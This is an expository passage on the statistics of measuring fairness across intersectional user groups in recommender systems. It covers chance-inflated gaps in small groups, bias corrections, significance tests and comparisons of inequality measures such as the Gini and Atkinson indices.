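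### Learning separately for each combination

Re-ranking treats the recommender as fixed. Another approach uses group membership while the recommender learns. Ling and Ziani analyse a platform that shows each visitor a few items, observes their ratings, and updates its estimates.

Giving everyone the same recommendations serves some users worse when groups have different tastes. In a version of the paper's example with five-item lists, two thirds of users belong to a majority and one third to a minority. Two films please everyone, three please only the majority and three please only the minority. The best single list contains the two shared films and the three majority films, so majority users like all five and minority users like two. A platform that knows each user's group can give everyone five films they like. More data cannot close this difference while everyone gets the same list.

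Ling and Ziani's "group-blind" platform uses no information about the current visitor, whereas a deep recommender that leaves out gender still uses the user's history. Their result therefore does not mean that a recommender must use gender or age to be fair.

The simplest of the methods compared for learning from groups keeps separate estimates for each combination of attributes, such as young women who like fantasy. For every combination, the average shortfall from the best possible list tends to zero as visitors arrive, but the guarantee depends on how many visitors that combination has had. A combination that makes up 1% of users therefore needs roughly a hundred times as much total traffic as the whole population would need to reach the same guarantee.

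Other methods pool data by single group instead of by combination. One keeps estimates for all women, all young users and all fantasy readers, and gives each visitor the list from whichever of their groups has the highest estimated ratings. Another mixes items from several of the visitor's groups in one list. Both use much more data per estimate, but neither can represent a taste found only among people who belong to a particular combination of groups.

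Simulations with ratings from Goodreads (books) and BoardGameGeek (board games) showed this trade-off. Pooling could do better when a combination's tastes resembled those of its groups, while separate learning did better when combinations within the same group preferred different items. In the earlier film service, the gender and age averages were all equal, even though young women and older men got good lists and older women and young men got poor ones. If tastes followed the same pattern, pooling by gender and age would not help the two badly served groups, and the platform would have to learn each combination's tastes separately.

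## Gaps produced by chance in small groups

A repair is worthwhile only if the gap it targets is real, and a measured gap can be large even when a recommender serves every group equally well. Each group's score is an average over a limited number of users, and in FairRec's tests each user contributes a single held-out item. A group's true score is the value this average would approach if the test covered many more users like its members and many more of their choices. The measured score will be above the true score if more members than usual happened to choose films that the network ranked first, and below it if fewer did.

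The typical size of the error is the standard error. If per-user scores in a group have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ users has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s = 0.35$, which is plausible for reciprocal rank, $\sigma$ is 0.008 for the 1,709 women in MovieLens but 0.13 for a group of seven people.

The maximum gap is especially sensitive to these errors because it uses only the highest and lowest averages, which often belong to the groups with the largest errors in each direction. Suppose 294 equally large groups have the same true score and normally distributed errors. About two thirds of the measured scores lie within one standard error of the true score, but the highest is on average about 2.9 standard errors above it and the lowest about 2.9 below, so the gap averages 5.7 standard errors. With 14 groups it averages 3.4, and with two groups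 1.1.

Adding an attribute creates more, smaller groups. Going from 14 groups to 294 raises the gap expected by chance from 3.4 to 5.7 standard errors. Each standard error also becomes 4.6 times as large because the groups have 1/21 as many members.

The measured gap is also too large on average when the groups really do differ. Let $B$ be the group with the highest true score and $W$ the one with the lowest. The maximum gap is the largest difference between any two groups, so in every test it is at least $m(B) - m(W)$. Since $m(B) - m(W)$ averages out to the true gap over many repeated tests, the maximum gap averages at least that much. This upward statistical bias is small when one group stands far above the rest and another far below, because chance then rarely changes which groups come first and last.

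### Upward bias in the usual measures

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the maximum gap, the ratio of the highest score to the lowest, and the variance of the group scores.

One simulation divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, so that group size ranged from 1,000 down to 33. The groups' true accuracies were evenly spaced between a lower limit and 0.9, and each person's result was randomly drawn as correct or incorrect according to their group's accuracy. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, all six measures of the gap between groups were higher on average than the true value. This bias grew with the number of groups, and it was present even when the lower limit was 0.9, which made all the groups equally accurate.

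Gaps produced by chance can mislead a tester who compares attributes. In Lum and colleagues' example, a model handles text from writers in 15 age groups and 40 languages. Even if the true differences are the same for both attributes, the measured gap will tend to be larger for language, and the tester may spend effort on the wrong problem. However, the number of groups does not reliably predict how much chance inflates the gap, because the inflation can be greater for an attribute with a few categories of very uneven size than for one with many categories of equal size.

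### Taking the noise out of a variance

Lum and colleagues give no formula for the bias of the maximum gap, but they do give one for the variance of the group scores. With $K$ groups and a standard error of $\sigma_k$ for group $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{measured}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

A tester can estimate each $\sigma_k$ from the data, subtract the average of the squared estimates, and replace a negative result with zero. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies still use it.

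For example, one of the simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group. The squared standard error of each group's measured accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032$. The true variance between groups is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.057. By the normal approximation, the gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies would average about 0.28.

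Testers usually estimate the uncertainty of the corrected figure with the bootstrap. From each group, they draw a new sample with as many people as the group contains, with replacement, so some people may appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

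Lum and colleagues found that this fails badly here. The resampling starts from measured scores, which already contain one round of noise, and adds a second round. For a group with true accuracy $\mu$ and $n$ members, the variance of a resampled score $Y^*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^*) = \frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n} - \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2}$$

This is almost twice the original $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. In the example, the resampled variances average about 0.0064 before any correction and 0.0032 after the ordinary correction, but the correct value is 0. The double-corrected estimate subtracts both rounds of noise. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance over 1,000 simulations with 100 groups.

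| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every group | all 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| from 0.1 to 0.9 | all 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the uncorrected column are partly inevitable, because a variance is positive unless all the scores are identical, so an interval of uncorrected variances almost never includes a true value of zero. But the intervals also missed the true value most of the time when the groups really differed.

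The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, census records of 48,842 Americans, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

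These formulas apply to results that are either right or wrong. For a recommender's per-user scores, the tester would replace $\mu(1-\mu)/n$ with the variance of the scores within the group, divided by the group's size.

### How much of the MovieLens gap could be chance

Guo and colleagues do not estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce in their tests. The rough calculation below, which is not a published result, estimates that gap for Wide & Deep on MovieLens. It assumes that every group has the same true MRR and that group averages are normally distributed. The comparison of women and men uses the real group sizes (1,709 and 4,331), and the other two rows divide the 6,040 users equally.

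The calculation also assumes a per-user standard deviation of 0.35. This would be the value if the network ranked the held-out film first for 15% of users, second for 12%, third for 10%, fourth for 8% and fifth for 7%, and left it off the list for the rest.

| Attributes | Groups | Users per group | Standard error | Average gap from chance alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1,709 and 4,331 | 0.008 and 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.0163 |
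| Gender, age | 14 | 431 | 0.017 | 0.06 | 0.0998 |
| Gender, age, occupation | 294 | 20.5 | 0.077 | 0.44 | 0.4819 |

The reported gap between women and men is twice the chance average, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in ten. With 14 equal groups, chance would produce a gap above 0.08 in only one test in twenty, so some of the 0.0998 gap is probably real. With all three attributes, chance gaps would average 0.44 and typically vary by about 0.04, so a gap of 0.48 would not be unusual. Chance could therefore explain almost all of the large increase that Guo and colleagues found when they added occupation.

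Averaging over five runs, as Guo and colleagues do, does not remove the bias. The gap tends to be too large in each run, so the average does too. All the runs also use the same users and held-out films.

The calculation is limited because real groups vary widely in size, which usually makes the chance gap larger. If 100 of the groups had ten members each, those groups alone would produce an average gap of about 0.56, more than the reported figure. The result also depends on the assumed standard deviation. For 294 groups, the chance gap would be 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.30 and 0.51 with one of 0.40. Per-user scores are also far from normally distributed, since about half are zero in the example above, and averages of ten or twenty such scores are still skewed. FairRec's size filter removes some groups, which lowers the chance gap.

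A chance gap of 0.44 also does not prove that the true gaps are zero, or that the true gap is the remaining 0.04. Independent sources of variation add as squares. If the true scores of the 294 groups also followed a normal distribution, a measured gap of 0.48 would imply a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{0.084^2 - 0.077^2} \approx 0.033$$

for the true scores, and so a true gap of around 0.19. The MovieLens result is compatible with equal treatment and also with a substantial disadvantage for some groups.

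What counts as chance also depends on the question. If the tester cares only about the 6,040 people in the data, the only relevant chance variation is in which film each person watched last, not in who joined the site. The assumed standard deviation includes both kinds of variation, so it is too high for that narrower question.

The same calculation gives a different result for the music dataset, LFM360K. The strictest TestSGD filter leaves at most 100 groups, each with at least 2,600 listeners. Chance would produce an average MRR gap of at most about 0.03, but the measured gap was 0.1406. Unless per-user scores vary far more than assumed, some groups of listeners do get worse recommendation lists than others.

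### Leaving out small groups

The simplest remedy is to exclude groups with too few users, as Guo and colleagues did in every test. Their threshold on MovieLens was probably seven users, but the printed value is unreliable, so it is worth checking the released code before reusing their figures.

Their TestSGD baseline shows what stricter filters do. These are the MRR gaps for Wide & Deep on MovieLens, reading the thresholds as fractions:

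| Smallest group allowed | Standard error at that size | MRR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 users | 0.132 | 0.4819 |
| 31 users | 0.063 | 0.2229 |
| 61 users | 0.045 | 0.1978 |

The gap falls by more than half when the minimum group size rises from 7 to 31 users. This would happen whether small groups were merely noisy or the system served small minorities worst, so filtering by size cannot distinguish the two explanations. It also does not remove the bias, since thirty equally served groups of 61 users would still show an average gap of about 0.18 by chance.

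A size filter mainly harms the people in the groups it removes. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small groups out of the analysis may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. A filter also gives companies a bad incentive, because they can remove a badly served group from the results by keeping fewer of its members in the test set. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a fairness measure should not reward a company for collecting less data or for dropping data about a group.

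Setting the threshold as a share of users causes a further problem, because the noise in a group's average depends on the group's size, not its share of all users. On a platform with 100 million users, a threshold of one thousandth would remove a group of almost 100,000 people, even though its average would have a standard error of only about 0.001. Setting a minimum number of users instead avoids this. With the standard deviation assumed above, a group needs about 306 members for a standard error of 0.02.

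### Tests that adapt to group size

A tester can keep every group, however small, and report how uncertain its score is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers. It compares the share of favourable predictions in a group with the share among everyone else, and reports a disparity only if a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

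The method sorts people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether their prediction is favourable. If every cell has at least 30 people, it uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every possible set of cell probabilities as equally likely and then updates on the observed counts. It draws many sets of probabilities from the updated estimate, calculates the difference for each, and uses the middle 95% of those differences as the interval.

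The normal approximation can be badly wrong for tiny groups. In one test on the Adult data, a group contained two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The normal approximation gave an interval from −0.204 to −0.192, which seems to show a precisely measured disadvantage. The interval was narrow because both girls got the same prediction, which made the estimated variation within the group zero, even though two people reveal almost nothing about the group. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two identical results always gives the same result. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. For a group of 1,522 Black people, the three intervals were nearly identical.

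Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before a test can no longer detect a disadvantage, which they call the resolution limit. If half the population gets an unfavourable prediction, at least nine members of a group of ten must get one before the test detects a disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets one, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions.

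One study compared an adaptive test with a fixed rule that reports any difference above 0.1, using 20 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. For one small group in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the fixed rule reported unfairness in about half of the divisions, while the adaptive test never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the adaptive test detected a difference that was too small for the fixed rule to report. The adaptive test's results still changed between divisions for some groups.

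The experiments cover only yes-or-no predictions, but the underlying theorem applies to any smooth function of the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes. With a list of five items, a user's reciprocal rank has six possible values, so a group's MRR is such a function:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = p_1 + \frac{p_2}{2} + \frac{p_3}{3} + \frac{p_4}{4} + \frac{p_5}{5}$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the held-out item appears in position $r$. The Bayesian version would make a badly served group look better, because its prior has the same effect as adding six imaginary users, one for each possible outcome. If none of the seven people in a group had their held-out item on the list, the estimated MRR would be 0.18 instead of 0, though with a wide interval.

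Failing to detect a disparity does not show that the system is fair, which is why Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the choice of starting hypothesis matters. They compare each group with a minimum standard. An "optimist" presumes the system meets the standard until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes it does not.

Suppose the standard is that at least half of a group's members should find their held-out item on the list. If only 40% of a group of 20 do, the 90% interval runs from 22% to 58%. The system passes under the optimistic rule, which uses the upper end of the interval, and fails under the pessimistic rule, which uses the lower end. With 2,000 members, the interval would be 38% to 42%, and the system would fail under both. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the optimistic rule could discourage data collection, because a badly served group passes as long as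 it stays small. In their experiments on 18 datasets, however, the score under this rule mostly rose as they added data about the critical group, apparently because the model improved.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 294 equally served groups at the 5% level, about 15 will fail by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on Ferrara and colleagues' method, counts violations with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. But stricter tests miss more real problems. An uncorrected test would detect a true shortfall of 0.15 in MRR in a group of 20 only about half the time, and correcting for 294 groups would make detection much rarer.

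*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also introduces a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains zero. If a group's measured disparity is −0.10 and its interval runs from −0.16 to −0.04, the significant excess is 0.04. If the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.05 instead, the excess is 0.

The paper's training method, SAFER, uses a similar test to decide which disparities to reduce. On the German Credit data, where almost no disparity was statistically certain, SAFER's prediction error (log loss) was about 0.53. A version that also penalised disparities that could be due to chance had an error of 0.69, about the same as giving every applicant a probability of one half. But SAFER may leave a real disadvantage in a small group uncorrected because the evidence for it is too weak.

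### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce, without assuming a normal distribution. The tester keeps each user's score, reassigns the group labels at random, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the gaps from shuffled labels, it is significant at the 5% level.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) studied this method for two groups in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. They point out that plain shuffling tests whether the two groups have identical distributions, while a fairness tester usually wants to know whether their averages are equal. Groups with equal averages can fail the test too often if their scores vary by different amounts.

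Suppose a group of 20 users and a group of 2,000 have the same true MRR, but the standard deviation of users' scores is 0.45 in the small group and 0.30 in the large one. The difference between the group means then has a standard error of 0.10. Shuffling scores between the groups gives a standard error of only 0.07, because most of the shuffled scores come from the large group, where they vary less. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would therefore give them about 19% of the time.

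DiCiccio and colleagues address this by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, both for the real groups and after each shuffle. This "Studentized" test has the right error rate in large samples, but the estimated standard error is unreliable for groups of a few users.

A tester could extend shuffling to the maximum gap by randomly assigning the 6,040 MovieLens users to the 294 groups, keeping the real group sizes. This would replace the rough calculation above with one that uses the actual scores and sizes. It would take little computation, about six million additions for a thousand shuffles, because the recommender does not need to produce new lists. To test whether occupation matters beyond gender and age, the tester could shuffle occupations only among users of the same gender and age band. A significant result would show that the groups differ somewhere, but not that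 the two extreme groups are the right ones to repair.

### Confirming the groups on fresh data

A tester can find the groups with the highest and lowest scores in one set of data, then measure the difference between the same two groups in a separate set. The second difference has no upward bias as an estimate of the true difference between those two groups. No pair of groups can differ by more than the true maximum gap, so the second difference is on average no larger than that gap. The first difference tends to be too high and the second too low, so together they give a rough range for the true maximum gap.

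If all 294 groups had the same true MRR, the first gap would average 0.44 and the second would average zero. With about 20 users per group, the second gap would have a standard error of 0.11, so it would fall between −0.21 and 0.21 in about 95% of tests. The tester has to subtract the groups in the same order both times and keep a negative result, because taking the absolute value would bring back some of the upward bias.

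Splitting the users into two halves provides fresh data, but it halves groups that are already small. The tester could instead use every user's second-to-last choice to find the groups and last choice to confirm them. This removes gaps caused by luck in a single choice, but it tests the same people twice, so it cannot show whether other people with the same attributes would also get poor lists.

A live platform can repeat the check each time it tests its recommender. If 294 equally served groups of the same size were tested twice independently, the chance of the same group coming last both times would be 1 in 294. If group sizes differed, very small groups would come last in both tests more often because their averages vary most, but their data also accumulate. Seven people who each make one new choice a week supply 350 choices in 50 weeks, enough to show fairly precisely how well the system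 serves those seven people.

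## Other measures of difference among groups

Two recommenders can have the same maximum gap and still serve very different numbers of people badly. Suppose a tester scores three systems on four groups of equal size:

- System A scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40.
- System B scores 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40.
- System C scores 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80.

The maximum gap is 0.20 for A, B and C, but A serves a quarter of its users poorly and B serves half poorly. Even the worst-served groups in C get better lists than anyone gets from A or B. Researchers use several other measures that distinguish such cases.

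| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Min-max ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean difference between pairs | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.247 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Gini index | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| Atkinson index | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
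| Average of the worst quarter | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Largest size-weighted deviation | 0.0375 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Higher is better for the min-max ratio and the worst quarter, and lower is better for the rest. Chance differences in small groups make all of these measures look worse than they should, just as they do with the maximum gap.

### The min-max ratio

Ghosh and colleagues divide the lowest group score by the highest, so equal groups give a ratio of 1. Like the maximum gap, this ratio uses only the highest and lowest scores, so A and B both have a ratio of 0.50. C has a higher ratio, 0.75, because a difference of 0.20 is a smaller proportion of a higher score.

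The ratio resembles the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which one group's pass rate should be at least 80% of another's. All three systems would fail that standard, although the rule applies to selection decisions and not to recommendation quality.

One drawback of the ratio is that it depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. In the bar exam example, the share of passing graduates whom the model wrongly predicted would fail ranged from 0.2% to 6.5% across groups, which gives a ratio of 0.037. If the tester counts the passing graduates whom the model identified correctly, the rates range from 93.5% to 99.8% and the ratio is 0.937. The maximum gap is 0.063 either way. The same problem arises for a recommender if the tester can report the share of users whose held-out item either did or did not reach the list.

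A single group with a score of 0 also makes the ratio 0, however well the system serves everyone else. Gohar and Cheng note that the ratio covers every subgroup, but that sparse data becomes a problem as the number of attributes grows.

### Typical differences between groups

The standard deviation uses every group's distance from the average. For $K$ groups with scores $m_k$ and average $\bar m$,

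$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k - \bar m)^2}$$

The average for A is 0.35, with one group 0.15 below it and three groups 0.05 above it, so the standard deviation is 0.087. In B, every group is 0.10 from the average of 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.10. B is worse by this measure because more of its groups are badly served.

Some researchers divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$, as Lum and colleagues do in their formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Dividing by $K-1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.100 for A and 0.115 for B. The standard deviations of two systems are therefore comparable only if both use the same divisor.

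The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the groups from $\bar m$. It does not square the distances, so it gives less weight to groups far from the average. Another measure averages the differences between all pairs of groups. Three of the six pairs in A differ by 0.20, for an average of 0.10, while four pairs in B differ by 0.20, for an average of 0.133. Both measures are often abbreviated to MAD. Rampisela and colleagues use the second one, but the formula in Rampisela's thesis gives half the values in the thesis's tables, because the formula adds up each pair's difference once and divides by twice the number of pairs.

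These measures cannot separate B from C, since adding 0.40 to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

### Differences relative to average quality

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score. It is 0.333 for B and 0.143 for C, so the same absolute differences produce a lower value when the system serves everyone better.

The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, is the average absolute difference between the scores of two groups drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the average score. In B, half of the 16 possible draws give a difference of 0.20 and the rest give 0, so the average difference is 0.10 and the index is $0.10/0.60 = 0.167$.

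The Atkinson index, also from the study of incomes, gives extra weight to low scores. In the version that Rampisela and colleagues use, with groups of equal size and no variation within them,

$$\mathrm{Atk} = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar m}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{m_k}\right)^2$$

The squared term is 0.291 for B, so B counts as equivalent to a system that gives every group a score of 0.291, 2.9% below B's actual average of 0.30. A parameter $\varepsilon$, here 0.5, controls how much weight low scores receive. Rampisela and colleagues keep it below 1 because many users score 0 and higher values would involve dividing by zero.

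Multiplying every score by the same number leaves all three measures unchanged. This is also true of the generalised entropy index, which Lum and colleagues found in two fairness toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT. One common version of the index equals half the square of the coefficient of variation, so the two rank systems in the same order. Microsoft's FairLearn uses the maximum gap and a ratio of the highest and lowest scores.

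### The average of the worst-served quarter

This measure averages the scores of the lowest 25% of groups. It is 0.20 for A and B and 0.60 for C. A company can reduce the maximum gap by making the best-served groups' lists worse, but doing so does not improve this measure, because it uses only the worst-served groups' scores.

With four groups, the worst quarter is one group, and with 12 groups it is three. The measure does not account for group size, so several tiny groups can determine the result.

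### Deviation weighted by group size

A tester can also adapt the size-weighted measure that Kearns and colleagues define for classifiers. With group scores in place of the rates of positive decisions, it becomes

$$\max_G \; \frac{|G|}{N}\,\big|m(G) - m\big|$$

where $N$ is the number of users and $m$ is their average score. The worst group in A is 0.15 below the average and contains a quarter of the users, which gives 0.0375. Every group in B is 0.10 from the average, which gives 0.025. B therefore looks fairer than A although it serves twice as many people badly, because a second low-scoring group lowers the average against which the tester compares both.

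The result can reverse when the tester includes larger groups, as Kearns and colleagues intend. If the two low-scoring groups in B are young women and older women, then women as a whole make up half the users and score 0.10 below the average. This gives B a figure of 0.05, which is worse than A's 0.0375. If the low-scoring groups are instead older women and young men, the gender and age averages are all equal and B's figure stays at 0.025.

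Weighting each group's difference by the group's size greatly reduces the data a tester needs. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ combinations, but Kearns and colleagues show that a sample of roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ people is enough to estimate the weighted differences for all of them to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Going from 10 attributes to 20 doubles the required sample, although the number of combinations grows about a thousandfold.

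### A comparison on three datasets

Rampisela and colleagues computed nine existing measures and the Atkinson index on the same recommendations. They used three datasets, and the groups in each combine three attributes.

| Dataset | Attributes | Test users | Groups | Smallest group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | gender, age, occupation | 620 | 12 | 2 | 279 |
| JobRec (job titles) | degree, experience, field of study | 523 | 36 | 1 | 70 |
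| LFM-1B (music artists) | gender, age, continent | 16,611 | 29 | 1 | 4,260 |

The recommenders were four small language models released in 2024: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The team divided each dataset into early, middle and late periods. Each prompt listed up to ten of the user's choices from the early period, followed by up to ten from the middle period as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more. The team counted a recommendation as correct if its name was similar enough to one of the user's choices from the late period. The models had no list of candidates to choose from, whereas the network in FairRec's test ranks 50 items.

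Each model ran once with the user's three sensitive attributes in the prompt and once without, which gave eight sets of recommendations per dataset. Including the attributes usually had little effect on recommendation quality. The main exception was Ministral on the music data, where average NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208. Rampisela and colleagues suggest that this model's relatively high gender bias may be the reason.

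The maximum gap changed much more than average quality did. On the job data, including the attributes lowered GLM-4's gap from 0.500 to 0.083. One person could account for the 0.500 gap, since a group of one has an NDCG of 0.5 if the only correct job title is third in the list.

### Disagreement on the music data

These are the music results with the attributes in the prompt. All the group measures use NDCG.

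| | GLM-4 | Llama-3.1 | Ministral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average NDCG over users | 0.463 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Maximum gap | 0.604 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.331 |
| Standard deviation | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Mean difference between pairs | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.309 | 0.356 | 0.841 | 0.545 |
| Gini index | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.358 | 0.298 |
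| Atkinson index | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5 is the fairest model by the maximum gap, the standard deviation and the mean difference between pairs, but the least fair by the Atkinson index and the worst quarter. GLM-4 is the fairest by every measure that takes the level of quality into account.

Qwen2.5's gap is small because its recommendations are poor. Its lowest group score cannot be higher than the average of the worst quarter, 0.043, so its best-served group scored at most $0.043 + 0.331 = 0.374$. Even that group got worse lists than GLM-4's average listener. Choosing the model with the smallest maximum gap would therefore give nearly everyone worse recommendations.

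Generalised cross entropy, another of the nine measures, shows how many groups scored exactly 0. It compares each group's share of the summed group scores with an equal share. A group score of 0 would cause a division by zero, so the team substitutes a tiny number, and on the music data each such group then adds about 113 to the result. The published values are almost exact multiples of 113, from 113 to 565, so in every run between one and five of the 29 groups scored 0.

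The min-max ratio is therefore 0 for all eight runs and cannot rank them. On this dataset, the maximum gap equals the score of the best-served group, so a smaller gap means worse lists for that group. The groups that scored 0 are probably tiny. In Rampisela's thesis, which appears to assign some listeners to different groups, five of the 29 groups have three members or fewer. The thesis also gives Qwen2.5's maximum gap as 0.378 instead of 0.331, but this is still the smallest gap.

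### Measures that depend on group size

The F-statistic, a standard tool for comparing several averages, divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, after adjusting for the numbers of groups and users. If all groups have the same true score, it should be close to 1. It is therefore the only one of the nine measures with a built-in comparison against chance.

On MovieLens the eight values run from 0.468 to 1.645. With 12 groups and 620 users, a value would have to exceed about 1.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so chance could explain the differences between groups in every run. On the music data the threshold is about 1.5 and the values run from 1.809 to 4.385, so the differences are significant in every run. Qwen2.5 with attributes has the highest value and GLM-4 with attributes the lowest, the opposite of their order by maximum gap. The test is unreliable on the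 job data because at least 93% of users scored 0 in every run.

A version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, also uses group size, but in a way that seems unsuitable for this purpose. It compares each group's share of the summed group averages with its share of the users. Suppose 900 men and 100 women both have an average NDCG of 0.30. Each group has half of the summed averages, but men are 90% of the users, so the divergence is

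$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74$$

The measure would be zero, which counts as perfectly fair, only if men's average score were nine times women's. Rampisela and colleagues chose this version because it is popular. Comparing each group's share with an equal share would better match the usual idea of group fairness.

### Inequality within groups

Rampisela and colleagues also tested whether a recommender that treats groups alike treats individuals alike. They calculated the standard deviation, Gini index and Atkinson index between groups, and then between all users by treating each user as a group. On MovieLens, GLM-4 without the sensitive attributes has a Gini index of 0.130 between the 12 groups and 0.705 between the 620 users.

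The Gini index can be much lower between groups than among their individual members. In one example, a group of 11 music listeners has an average NDCG of 0.546, and a group of 901 has an average of 0.471. The index is 0.037 between the two groups but 0.446 among their 912 members, because recommendation quality varies widely inside each group.

The Atkinson index splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

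$$1 - \mathrm{Atk}_{\text{individual}} = (1 - \mathrm{Atk}_{\text{between}})(1 - \mathrm{Atk}_{\text{within}})$$

For GLM-4 on MovieLens, the index is 0.636 for individuals and 0.015 between groups, so the within-group part is $1 - 0.364/0.985 \approx 0.63$. Almost all of the inequality is between people of the same gender, age band and occupation class. Adding attributes to form smaller groups left inequality within groups about the same for most measures.

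The between-group part reduces each group to a single score with the same square-root formula, rather than using the group's average. This formula lowers the score of a group whose members get very unequal lists. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of another group score 1 and the other half 0, both groups average 0.5, but their reduced scores are 0.5 and 0.25. The between-group Atkinson index is therefore 0.029, although the maximum gap is 0.

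Rampisela and colleagues conclude that recommendations can be fair to groups and much less fair to individuals. The figures support the claim about groups better than the claim about individuals, because much of the inequality between individuals could be luck. In the MovieLens run, only 37.7% of users had any correct film in their list of ten. The Gini index is always at least as large as the share of people who score 0, so it could not have been below 0.623. That minimum would be the same if the recommender gave every user a 37.7% chance of a correct film. A tester would have to measure the same users' lists repeatedly to find out how much of the inequality is lasting.

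For models that output a continuous score, Ghosh and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for every pair of groups and reporting the largest. A tester could apply this to per-user quality scores. Suppose 40% of one group score 0, 20% score 0.5 and 40% score 1, while the shares in another group are 10%, 80% and 10%. Both groups average 0.5, but the divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.83. The method needs large groups, because the divergence can become infinite if a score that occurs in one group never occurs in the other.

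### Whether one measure can stand in for another

Rampisela and colleagues tested whether fairness measures rank systems in the same order, in which case a tester would need only one of them. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed, and treated rankings as equivalent from 0.9 upwards. No measure of inequality between individuals was consistently equivalent to any measure of differences between groups. The closest match was between the coefficient of variation across groups and the Gini and Atkinson indices across individuals, with tau values from 0.64 to 0.79.

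The Gini and Atkinson indices did at least rank the same model fairest for groups as for individuals on all three datasets. Rampisela and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester without data on sensitive attributes could use the individual versions to estimate which model is fairest to groups. Eight runs per dataset are a weak basis for a general rule. By standard deviation, the fairest model was not always the same for groups and individuals. On MovieLens, Llama-3.1 without attributes had the smallest standard deviation between individuals but also the lowest average NDCG.

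### Limits of the measures

Rampisela's thesis divides the weaknesses of fairness measures into theoretical, empirical and conceptual ones. Much of the thesis concerns fairness to items, but the same problems affect measures for groups of users.

The theoretical weaknesses come from the formulas. Some measures have no known upper limit, so a score of 50 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the worst possible value is 100 or 1,000. Others cannot reach the ends of their stated range. The Gini index nominally runs from 0 to 1, but with $K$ groups it cannot exceed $(K-1)/K$, so it is at most 0.5 for two genders and 0.97 for 36 job-seeker groups. Comparing a Gini index for gender with one for individuals therefore exaggerates the difference.

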